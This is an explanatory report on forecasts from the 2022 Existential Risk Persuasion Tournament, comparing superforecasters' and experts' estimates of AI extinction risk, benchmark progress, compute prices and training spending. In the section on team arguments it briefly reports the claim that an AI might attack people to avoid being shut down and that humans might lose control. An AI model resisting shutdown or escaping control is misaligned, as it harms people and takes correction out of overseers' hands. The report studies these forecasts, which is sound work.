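# Near-term AI forecasts and AI extinction forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

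## The tournament and how its forecasts were collected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. Both groups forecast the chance of human extinction by 2100 and dozens of more ordinary matters, such as the cost of the largest AI training run (the computation that produces one AI model) and AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

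On AI the answers make an odd pattern. The median AI expert gave extinction caused by AI about eight times the probability that the median superforecaster gave it, yet on most near-term AI questions the two groups stood much closer together. And once 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, the groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

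The project began in the summer of 2021, when the economist Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered superforecasting, applied for a grant. Karger described its origins in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The best-known estimates at the time were the philosopher Toby Ord's own, which he had published in a table in his book *The Precipice*. Other estimates were hard to compare, because "AI risk" could mean anything from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, and gave participants about three pages explaining what would count as an AI catastrophe.

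Most of the results are in three publications. The Forecasting Research Institute released a working paper, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, in July 2023. Karger says it has 800 pages and 2,000 footnotes and advises against reading it through; the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main findings. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, scores the near-term questions.

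### Who took part

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some early forum posts, including Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Those figures must be wrong, since 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI catastrophe.

The superforecasters had track records from Good Judgment Project tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics and over horizons of two years or less. The experts had to apply. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the typical expert as someone who worked on these risks in an academic department, a research lab or a think tank.

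The experts were not a representative sample of their fields, and the organisers did not claim they were. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives AI risk a lot of attention, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often, at 51% against 19% for superforecasters, according to readers discussing the working paper under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Experts who stayed for four months of debate about existential risk were plausibly more worried about it than colleagues who left, so some of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts may come from which experts joined and stayed.

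A further problem is that many of the AI questions drew only a handful of AI experts. The organisers had asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions. The counts below are from Hadshar, given as ranges where the number of respondents varied between parts of a question. The first row is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, and the last comes from a survey taken after the tournament.

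| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms general AI | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| Date of "advanced AI" | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| General AI by 2070 (later survey) | 78 | 59 | 23 |

The median of five answers is the third-highest answer, so replacing one forecaster can change it a lot. Five AI experts who forecast the chance of explosive economic growth by 2100 during the tournament had a median of 25%. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the later survey, the median was 5%. The conditions had also changed, so sample size may not be the whole explanation, but the 25% figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily. On questions that few AI experts answered, the median of all experts is more stable, but it includes people whose expertise is in nuclear weapons or viruses.

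### Four stages of argument

In the first stage, every participant forecast alone. In the second, the organisers put superforecasters and experts into separate teams, whose members discussed the questions and could then revise their forecasts. In the third, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. In the fourth, members of the merged teams saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could update their own forecasts one last time. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022. Participants kept individual forecasts throughout, so teams never had to agree on a number, but each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments.

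For questions about 2024 and 2030, the organisers promised prizes for accuracy, to be paid after those dates. For questions about later years, they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. These were the only rewards in the first stage, when participants worked alone. From the second stage on, the organisers also offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other people's forecasts well.

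Clancy reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and treats the forecasts as the best anyone could feasibly have obtained. Participants who commented under the institute's announcement criticized the format. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic question, then waiting more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another wanted calls because comment threads seemed a poor place to change anyone's mind.

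Karger and colleagues found that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as probability theory prescribes, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when no result could prove them wrong for decades. Forecasts did move somewhat within the groups. By Hadshar's figures, the spread of superforecasters' median estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two people could have produced that growth.

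### Two kinds of question, and why medians

When forecasting an event, participants estimated its probability by each of several dates. For AI extinction, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world population below 5,000 by 2030, 2050 and 2100. For AI catastrophe, they estimated the chance by the same dates that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Clancy counts 59 questions in the tournament and the institute counts 172, presumably because many questions had several dates and parts.

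For quantities such as costs or benchmark scores, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, which show both their central guess and how unsure they were. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might enter $40 million as the 50th percentile for the cost of the largest training run and $300 million as the 95th. This forecaster thinks the cost is equally likely to be above or below $40 million, and has a 5% chance of being above $300 million.

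Published results are nearly always group medians, because a single extreme answer can distort a mean. The median superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million, but the highest answer from any superforecaster at the first stage was 21.9%. In a group of 89, that answer alone would raise the mean to about 0.25%, more than 2,000 times the median. Medians are also less affected by careless entries, which participants reported seeing, including probabilities that were higher for 2030 than for 2050. A median doesn't show whether a group's answers cluster around it or split into camps. The gap ratio, which is the experts' median divided by the superforecasters' median on the same question, has the same limitation.

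The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities, a problem that mostly doesn't affect near-term questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public about extinction, their median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages. Replying to a reader under the institute's announcement, an employee expected a weaker effect in the tournament, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems right, but the effect in the public survey was nearly six orders of magnitude, so even a much weaker one could matter to an eightfold gap.

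### Scoring with an answer and without one

When the outcome of a question is known, scoring is simple. A common rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 25%. If the event happens, they score (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.25 − 1)² ≈ 0.56, so the second forecaster does better. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and about 0.06, and the first does better.

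Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 10%, and reports 10%, expects a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Reporting either 0% or 20% instead worsens the expected score to 0.10. Statisticians call such a rule "proper". Percentile forecasts need a different formula, which can be built on the same principle.

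Scoring forecasts against outcomes does not work for extinction, and the long wait is only one reason. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who said 3% will score 0.0009 and one who said 0.4% will score 0.000016, both almost perfect. If humanity does not survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts or award the prize.

The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) set out the idea in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* a few months before the tournament opened. In its basic form, organisers assign skilled forecasters at random to separate teams, and each team predicts the median forecast of another. The result is available within days, even for a question about 2100. Tournament participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the superforecasters and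 of the experts.

Suppose the superforecasters' median for some risk is 1% and the experts' median is 5%. A participant who predicted medians of 2% and 5% was off by one percentage point on the first and exactly right on the second. A participant who predicted 6% and 10% was off by five points on both, and so gets a worse reciprocal score. The participants' own estimates of the risk don't affect these scores.

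The argument that reciprocal scoring encourages forecasters to think about the risk itself comes from game theory. If every forecaster expects the others to study the question and report a sincere best guess, the surest way to predict their median is to study the question too, and no one gains by doing anything else. But other arrangements are also stable, such as forecasters colluding on a number or all falling back on the same lazy guess. Karger and colleagues want ground rules that make such strategies impractical, and they call the method a silver standard, to be trusted only as far as it has been tested against real outcomes. They report a high correlation between reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy, at least in the short run.

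It is unknown whether that correlation holds for forecasts about 2100. People who share a mistake can still predict one another's forecasts very well. The tournament also differed from the basic design because participants spent months reading one another's reasoning, so a good reciprocal score may partly reflect how closely a participant followed the discussion.

### The postmortem survey

The organisers used a postmortem survey, run from November 2022 to February 2023, to ask how likely extinction would be if advanced AI arrived, a question that was not in the tournament. Respondents got no reward for accuracy and did not work in teams. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the tournament's forecasts closed and while the survey was under way, so some respondents may have answered with it in mind. Only some tournament participants replied, so a sound comparison between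 the survey and the tournament has to use the same people in both.

The survey used two definitions of powerful AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or in which AI powers a comparably profound transformation. Transformative AI (TAI) meant a scenario in which world output in some year is more than 15% above the highest output in any earlier year. At 3% annual growth, the world economy takes nearly five years to expand that much. Recovery from a slump does not count, because output is compared with its previous peak. The TAI definition is purely economic, so even a world with extremely capable AI would not meet it if measured output grew by 10% a year.

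Respondents gave inconsistent forecasts for the same event. Hadshar notes that the experts' median for transformative AI by 2070 was 16%, while their median for output ever passing the same 115% mark by 2100 was 10%. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high, since it allows thirty more years. AI experts alone gave 15% and 5%, and the superforecasters made a smaller error of the same kind, with 3.8% and 3%. Perhaps people were responding to the phrase "transformative AI" more than to its definition.

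The survey also worded its extinction question differently. Respondents were asked to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The question did not include the tournament's 5,000-survivor threshold or specify that AI had to be the cause.

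## How far the groups differed on AI extinction and catastrophe

The organisers required every participant to forecast AI extinction and AI catastrophe, so 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered these questions, far more than answered most near-term AI questions. The medians in the table are from Hadshar, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap ratio | Gap in percentage points |
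|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 |

The median AI expert put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at about one in 33, and the median superforecaster at about one in 263. For AI catastrophe by 2100, the experts' forecast of 12% was 5.6 times the superforecasters' 2.13%. Hadshar describes it as "around four times" as high, which must be a mistake.

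The experts' forecast for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and 8 times theirs for 2100, but the difference in percentage points grows more than a hundredfold between those dates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the right measure depends on what someone wants to do with the forecasts. For a cost-benefit calculation, the ratio matters most. In a world of 8 billion people, the experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 means 240 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% means about 30 million. For someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5%, the absolute level matters more. The superforecasters' 2.13% is already below that limit, while the experts' 12% is more than double it.

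### Why the ratio is largest for 2030

Timing is probably part of the reason. Suppose two forecasters agree that advanced AI, once it exists, has a 5% chance of ending humanity. One gives it a 2% chance of existing by 2030 and the other gives it 0.02%. Their extinction forecasts for 2030 are then 0.1% and 0.001%, a ratio of 100. If they give it a 90% and a 60% chance of existing by 2100, their extinction forecasts for 2100 are 4.5% and 3%, a ratio of 1.5.

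The real medians look a little like this. AI experts placed about 37% of their extinction risk for the century before 2050, and superforecasters about 8%. (This is rough, because the median forecaster for 2050 need not be the median forecaster for 2100.)

Disagreement about timing can't be the whole reason, because something similar happens with nuclear weapons, which already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives medians for the same three dates, and the ratio between the groups' medians for nuclear extinction falls from 20 to 12 to 7. For nuclear catastrophe, where no median is below 0.5%, the ratio stays close to 2. So ratios for near dates may be inflated because the probabilities are tiny. For AI, the superforecasters' 2030 figures are tiny and the groups also disagree about timing, so the two effects are hard to separate.

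A ratio of tiny probabilities can also change greatly when one of them changes slightly. If the median superforecaster had answered 0.001% instead of 0.0001% for 2030, the ratio would have dropped from 200 to 20, although the answer would have changed by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Forecasters have little reason to choose carefully between those two answers, since either would score almost perfectly if humanity survives 2030. Karger points out that forecasters can't use experience to correct such forecasts either. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not happen, so no one will learn whether "1%" or "one in a million" was the better answer.

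The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is even more sceptical, and questions whether any specific estimate of this kind is justified enough to guide public policy. The ratio for 2100 is at least less sensitive to small changes than the one for 2030. Raising the superforecasters' median from 0.38% to 0.5% would only lower the 2100 ratio from 8 to 6.

### AI compared with nuclear and biological risks

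The gap on AI might not be specific to AI if experts gave higher estimates for every danger. The next table compares forecasts for 2100, using experts in the relevant field for each risk. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the medians for pathogens. The organisers asked about these in a survey after the tournament because they worried that open discussion of deadly pathogens could produce dangerous information. Only seven biology experts answered the survey.

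| Risk by 2100 | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Gap ratio | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 | 1% | 0.85% | 0.9 |

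In percentage points, the groups were much further apart on AI than on anything else. But their eightfold ratio on AI extinction is about the same as the ratio for nuclear weapons and far below that for engineered pathogens, though the pathogen ratio relies on a median of only seven people. On catastrophe, AI's ratio is the highest in the table.

Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would go on to kill nearly everyone. For nuclear weapons, this is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, and for engineered pathogens about 1% and 33%. The estimates for AI are proportionally closer, at 18% and 25%. So the groups disagreed about AI mainly over whether it would cause a catastrophe at all, whereas on the other two risks they disagreed more about how many people would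 survive one. The Forecasting Research Institute reads the nuclear forecasts in the same way, and suggests that the dispute there may be less about war than about nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight.

Some of the AI gap seems to reflect a general difference in outlook. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks. Forty-five experts from other fields also answered the nuclear questions, and their median for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8%, the same as the nuclear experts' and twice the superforecasters'. So the tournament's experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters even outside their own fields, perhaps because of who chose to take part. If experts' estimates were generally twice as high, which is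 a crude guess from one question, a nearly threefold gap on AI catastrophe remains to be explained.

Experts and superforecasters both put the probability of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%. Karger calls this one of his favourite findings because it is evidence against the idea that experts simply overestimate all small probabilities. The two groups mostly agreed where they had historical data to start from. Scientists can use millions of years of evidence to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and there is also a long record of epidemics.

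The groups also disagreed about extinction from causes other than AI while roughly agreeing on more ordinary questions. They gave 4% and 4.5% for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030, although only four nuclear experts answered. The mismatch is stranger in biology, where superforecasters expected more deadly laboratory leaks by 2050 than experts did, and also more biological attacks that kill over 100,000 people, yet the experts' estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens was 100 times higher. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall risk estimates to their estimates for particular routes. The experts may instead have been thinking of a route that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

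### What the teams argued

The teams argued partly about whether advanced AI would arrive this century. Forecasters with low estimates thought that making existing systems bigger would not be enough and that researchers would need breakthroughs, whose timing no one can predict. They also pointed to AI enthusiasts' long record of failed predictions. One team expected states, criminals and protesters to slow AI down by attacking it, for example by corrupting its training data. Forecasters on the other side said that AI had recently progressed faster than experts predicted. One thought that researchers ten years earlier would have considered systems such as PaLM, a large language model from Google, very unlikely by 2022. Several expected AI to speed up its own development once it could do AI research.

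Other arguments were about what advanced AI would do if it existed. The most common reason for a low extinction estimate was that killing all but 5,000 people is extremely hard. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 in uncontacted tribes. Another thought AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. Forecasters with low estimates also expected armies to fight back, governments to regulate, and people to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Those with high estimates listed ways AI could kill people, including engineered pathogens, nuclear war and control of supply chains. They argued that AI might attack people to avoid being shut down, or kill them as a side effect of something else. In one team's example, an AI system assigned to prevent rust removes oxygen from the atmosphere. They also doubted that people would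 keep control, since handing decisions to AI would be convenient and armies would want its speed.

The argument about remote survivors is a good reason to doubt that an AI system could cause extinction by hunting people down, but it has little force if the system makes the air unbreathable. The argument also can't explain much of the gap between the groups, because their forecasts still differed by a factor of 5.6 for AI catastrophe, which doesn't require killing people in the most remote places. The remaining explanation is disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive, whether it will be hostile or careless, and whether people can control it.

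Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful AI would become. Karger, one of the organisers, thought that both groups expected rapid progress and disagreed mainly about its risks and whether regulation would contain them. McCluskey's view has some support, since superforecasters' extinction estimates rose more than fourfold when they were asked in the postmortem survey to assume AGI by 2070, but the experts' estimates rose too.

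### Four months of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants. If people consider one another competent and honest, someone at 0.38% should raise their estimate just from learning that an informed group forecasts 3%, and someone at 3% should likewise lower theirs.

Karger and colleagues support their view that people were looking for confirmation with two findings about the participants most worried about AI. These participants gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where events would soon show whether they were right. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

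Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people has no particular reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024, so moderate short-run forecasts needn't be a sign of caution about being caught out. These participants' overestimate of how far others agreed with them is harder to explain innocently. Such overestimation is a common bias, and it suggests that they had not taken in how unconvinced the others were.

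McCluskey, quoted by a reader under Hadshar's post, gives more ordinary reasons for the failure. By this account, useful discussion mostly ended after a couple of weeks, although the debate stages lasted nearly three months. Participants spread their attention over 59 questions, when McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. In McCluskey's view, many superforecasters suspected that AI was being overhyped again and did not look closely enough to see why this time might be different.

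McCluskey's main success was with a forecaster who thought it was a mystery how AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the forecaster came to think the problem might be solvable. But the forecaster probably had other objections they never discussed. If each doubt takes that much work to resolve, a dozen people exchanging written comments won't resolve many.

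Participants may also have anchored on published estimates. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates, and a reader of Hadshar's post noticed that four of them were 5%, close to the experts' 3%. A participant who had put AI extinction at 22% suspected that others saw Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable answer and didn't want to go above it. Either kind of anchoring could have kept the experts from changing their forecasts, whatever the superforecasters said, though neither commenter could show that it happened.

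Forecasts on pathogens moved more, without any debate about extinction. Williams reports that superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens fell by roughly a factor of ten between surveys before and after the tournament, while the experts' rose slightly. The experts' change is hard to interpret because half of the 14 biology experts did not answer the second survey. The superforecasters' change, which widened the gap between the groups, is more reliable because 73 of the 89 answered both surveys.

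### Where the groups would spend money

The groups differed much less on how to divide resources among risks. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 extra researchers. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share of each in both surveys. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where no one was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. AI again came first, except among superforecasters in the later survey, who put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

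Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI risk was underfunded at the time, even if it deserved less money in total than nuclear risk. That fits their forecasts fairly well. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. So the two groups would fund the same risk first with the next $10,000, even though they disagreed eightfold about the size of the risk from AI.

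## How far the groups differed on benchmarks, computing costs, spending and the arrival of advanced AI

The tournament's questions on AI progress ranged from test scores in the next two years to economic growth by 2100. If the eightfold gap on AI extinction came from disagreement about how fast AI would improve, the two groups' answers to these questions should also have differed widely.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) reports that 31 or 32 superforecasters and between 14 and 21 experts answered each question on computing prices, spending and training efficiency. Only five or six of the experts were AI experts, so the best available comparison is between superforecasters and all experts. About a third of all experts specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general.

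### Benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

The organisers asked what score the best AI model would reach on each of three benchmarks. MATH is a set of problems from competitions for strong secondary-school students, with no answer options to choose from. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of whether a model has understood long passages of text. The organisers also asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians.

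Recent forecasts for two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, had been much too low, as tournament participants could have seen by looking up the latest scores. When researchers released MATH in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems. In an earlier contest, superforecasters predicted about 13% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. A paper published on 29 June 2022, as the tournament was starting, reported 50%. The same superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 57% by that month, and it reached 68%. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya and Piper, 2023) describes both forecasts as massive underestimates.

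The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved, presumably meaning those results or better ones. Across the three benchmarks and the IMO medal, AI experts gave an average of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. The experts' probability was 2.2 times the superforecasters' on QuALITY, the smallest ratio, and 3.7 times on the IMO, the largest.

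These ratios can make the groups look further apart than they were, because a modest difference in the score forecasters expect can more than double the probability they give to a high one. If one forecaster expects a benchmark score of 60% and another expects 68%, and each one's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the first gives a 9% chance to a score of 80% or more and the second gives it 21%. Those are almost exactly the probabilities that the superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave to the MATH result.

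### The price of computation

The organisers asked participants to forecast the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one gigaFLOPS (a billion arithmetic operations per second) on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar converted the answers into operations per dollar. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and their typical 90% range ran from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸.

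Their median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price of computation would halve about every 4.1 years, a roughly fivefold fall each decade. Some forecasters cited a historical trend of tenfold falls per decade and thought new technology, such as optical computing, might bring sudden drops. Others said that progress had slowed since 2010 and that chips were approaching physical limits. They also worried about a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

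Some participants unknowingly used old price data, so they forecast prices higher than buyers were already paying. Hadshar lists this among the reasons to expect cheaper computation than the forecasts suggest. It also makes the groups' disagreement on this question harder to interpret, since part of it may only reflect who had found the latest prices.

Hadshar describes the experts' forecasts on computing and spending as generally more aggressive than the superforecasters', by "around an order of magnitude", but that can't be right for spending in 2024, where the groups' medians differed by less than a factor of two. When Hadshar put each group's median forecasts into a model of when developers could afford enough computation for transformative AI, the results were similar for both groups.

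### Training efficiency on ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and AlexNet is a neural network that classified them unusually well in 2012. Later researchers found ways to match AlexNet's accuracy with much less computation. The organisers asked by what factor the computation needed would have fallen by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030.

The superforecasters' medians imply that the computation required would halve every 1.6 years between those dates. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) also gives the annual efficiency growth implied by each group's 5th and 95th percentiles, which is 23% to 58% for the superforecasters and 41% to 70% for the experts. The experts expected somewhat faster growth, but the ranges overlap.

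One team found no good reason to expect continued exponential growth rather than stagnation, and wrote, "No one seems to know." Another noticed that nobody had submitted an entry to OpenAI's public leaderboard for this measure. Some of the forecasters who gave the lowest numbers assumed that no one would do any more work on it. A forecaster could assume this and still expect AI to advance very quickly, because researchers might have moved on to harder problems. The ImageNet answers are therefore weak evidence of what either group thought about AI in general.

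### Spending on the largest training run

Superforecasters gave a median forecast of $35 million for the cost of computation in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median among all experts was $60 million, 1.7 times as high. The superforecasters' typical 90% range, $10 million to $70 million, included the experts' median.

Ajeya and Piper put both groups' forecasts of spending in 2030 at around $100 million to $180 million. Hadshar calculated that the superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years from 2024, which implies a median forecast of about $300 million for 2050.

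The groups differed much more on how high spending might go. In Hadshar's figures, the superforecasters' 95th percentile grows by 11% a year between 2024 and 2050, while the experts' grows by 19.5%. Over those 26 years, the superforecasters' figure grows about 15-fold and the experts' about 100-fold. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2050 is roughly $1 billion. The experts' must be at least $6 billion, since their 95th percentile for 2024 can't have been below their median of $60 million. The experts' forecast is therefore 1.7 times the superforecasters' at the median in 2024, and at least 6 times at the 95th percentile in 2050.

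Both groups nevertheless expected spending to grow much more slowly than it had been. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2023, after the tournament closed, that the cost of computation for an AI system's final training run had roughly tripled every year from 2009 to 2022. Participants couldn't have used this estimate, but most of the growth it measured had happened before the tournament opened.

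People with low spending forecasts multiplied the current cost of the largest runs by a modest factor. They said this cost had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that major companies were cutting budgets. They also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth of models, and thought a shortage of training text would keep language models small. People with high forecasts started from what a large company or a government could afford, and assumed that competition would quickly push spending towards that level. They argued that developers would spend more as AI earned more, and that a country might launch a project on the scale of the largest past national projects.

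The claim about stable costs was doubtful even then. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before forecasting closed. That was already more than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024. Participants could not have looked up the cost because OpenAI had not announced the model, but the question also covered unreleased models. Some teams considered secret training runs but listed them as a reason for a lower forecast, even though an expensive secret run should have raised it.

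### How the experts' spending forecasts came down

Lukas Finnveden looked up the spending question in the working paper and described how the forecasts changed, in a comment under Ajeya and Piper's essay. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after discussion. The superforecasters raised theirs, but by less. Finnveden thought the experts' forecasts were too low to begin with and looked much worse after the revision.

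Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who had been baffled by the spending forecasts, took Finnveden's comment as evidence of groupthink among superforecasters. In his experience, superforecasters deferred to one another a lot, which he found understandable because people in forecasting tournaments learn that other superforecasters are usually right.

The order of events is a problem for this explanation. The superforecasters' forecasts were even lower in the first stage, when everyone forecast alone, than at the end. Discussion in the tournament therefore can't have caused the low starting forecasts, and it moved the superforecasters toward the experts. The superforecasters may have shared habits from earlier tournaments, such as distrusting steep trends, but that is different from giving in to a group.

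Deference to the superforecasters explains the experts' change better. Many of the experts knew little about the cost of AI, and the superforecasters had a reputation for accuracy, so a specialist in pandemics could reasonably have deferred to them. The arguments about stable costs and shrinking budgets may also have persuaded people directly, since they sounded like facts and few participants could check them. Some of the apparent change might even have come from dropouts, if experts with high forecasts were more likely to leave.

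Another reader suggested that experts in general habitually fail to appreciate exponential growth. Someone else replied that transport experts consistently overestimate growth, which suggests that experts may have trouble adapting to a new trend in either direction.

The spending question shows that the two groups could influence each other. They barely changed their extinction forecasts, although they used the same website and worked in the same teams. A plausible reason is that a forecaster can learn the cost of a training run from a teammate, but no teammate could supply a comparable fact about extinction. Discussing spending did not make the experts more accurate, because actual spending turned out to be far above both groups' forecasts.

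### What participants knew about AI

Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who tried to persuade others that AI was dangerous, noticed no one in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey had the impression that the organisers had accepted experts with a respectable publication on some catastrophic risk, and thought these experts would probably do better than random guessing, but perhaps not by much. Neither group seemed to know much about AI that McCluskey didn't, so many of the forecast revisions may have been "the blind leading the blind".

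Participants were mostly anonymous to one another, so McCluskey could easily have missed a machine-learning specialist, especially one who said little. But a participant on the other side of the argument similarly complained that most of those worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious criticism of their views.

A biology expert who took part recalled having little to contribute on AI and going with what everyone else was predicting. If several experts did the same, the median of all experts on AI questions would move towards the superforecasters' median without anyone having changed their mind about AI. This could explain some of the closeness between the groups on near-term questions. It would matter less for the benchmarks and the IMO, because the institute's figures for those questions cover only AI experts.

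### The arrival of advanced AI

The organisers used two very different questions to ask when powerful AI would arrive. In the first, they asked for the date of the first publicly known "advanced AI", a single system that could do four things:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine;
- answer questions competently across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind employers set in job interviews;
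- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

The median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among both AI experts and all experts. Hadshar gives 90% ranges of 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for AI experts. The 14-year difference between the medians is small compared with either range.

Both groups, even the AI experts, expected advanced AI to arrive later than forecasters on the public site Metaculus did. When the tournament closed, Metaculus forecasters expected a weaker version of general AI in 2028 and a stronger one in 2040. The tournament's four criteria for advanced AI were harder to meet than those for the weaker version and easier than those for the stronger one.

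Teams that expected advanced AI sooner said that models might keep improving predictably as developers made them larger, and that war could start an AI arms race. They also gave weight to the views of people who had long studied the question, who tended to expect it sooner. Teams that expected it later replied that this reasoning put too much weight on a few recent years. One of the more unusual arguments for a later arrival was that humanity may live in a simulation in which building general AI is impossible.

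In the second question, participants estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The answers depend on what participants thought Bostrom would count as general intelligence, and only five answers came from AI experts.

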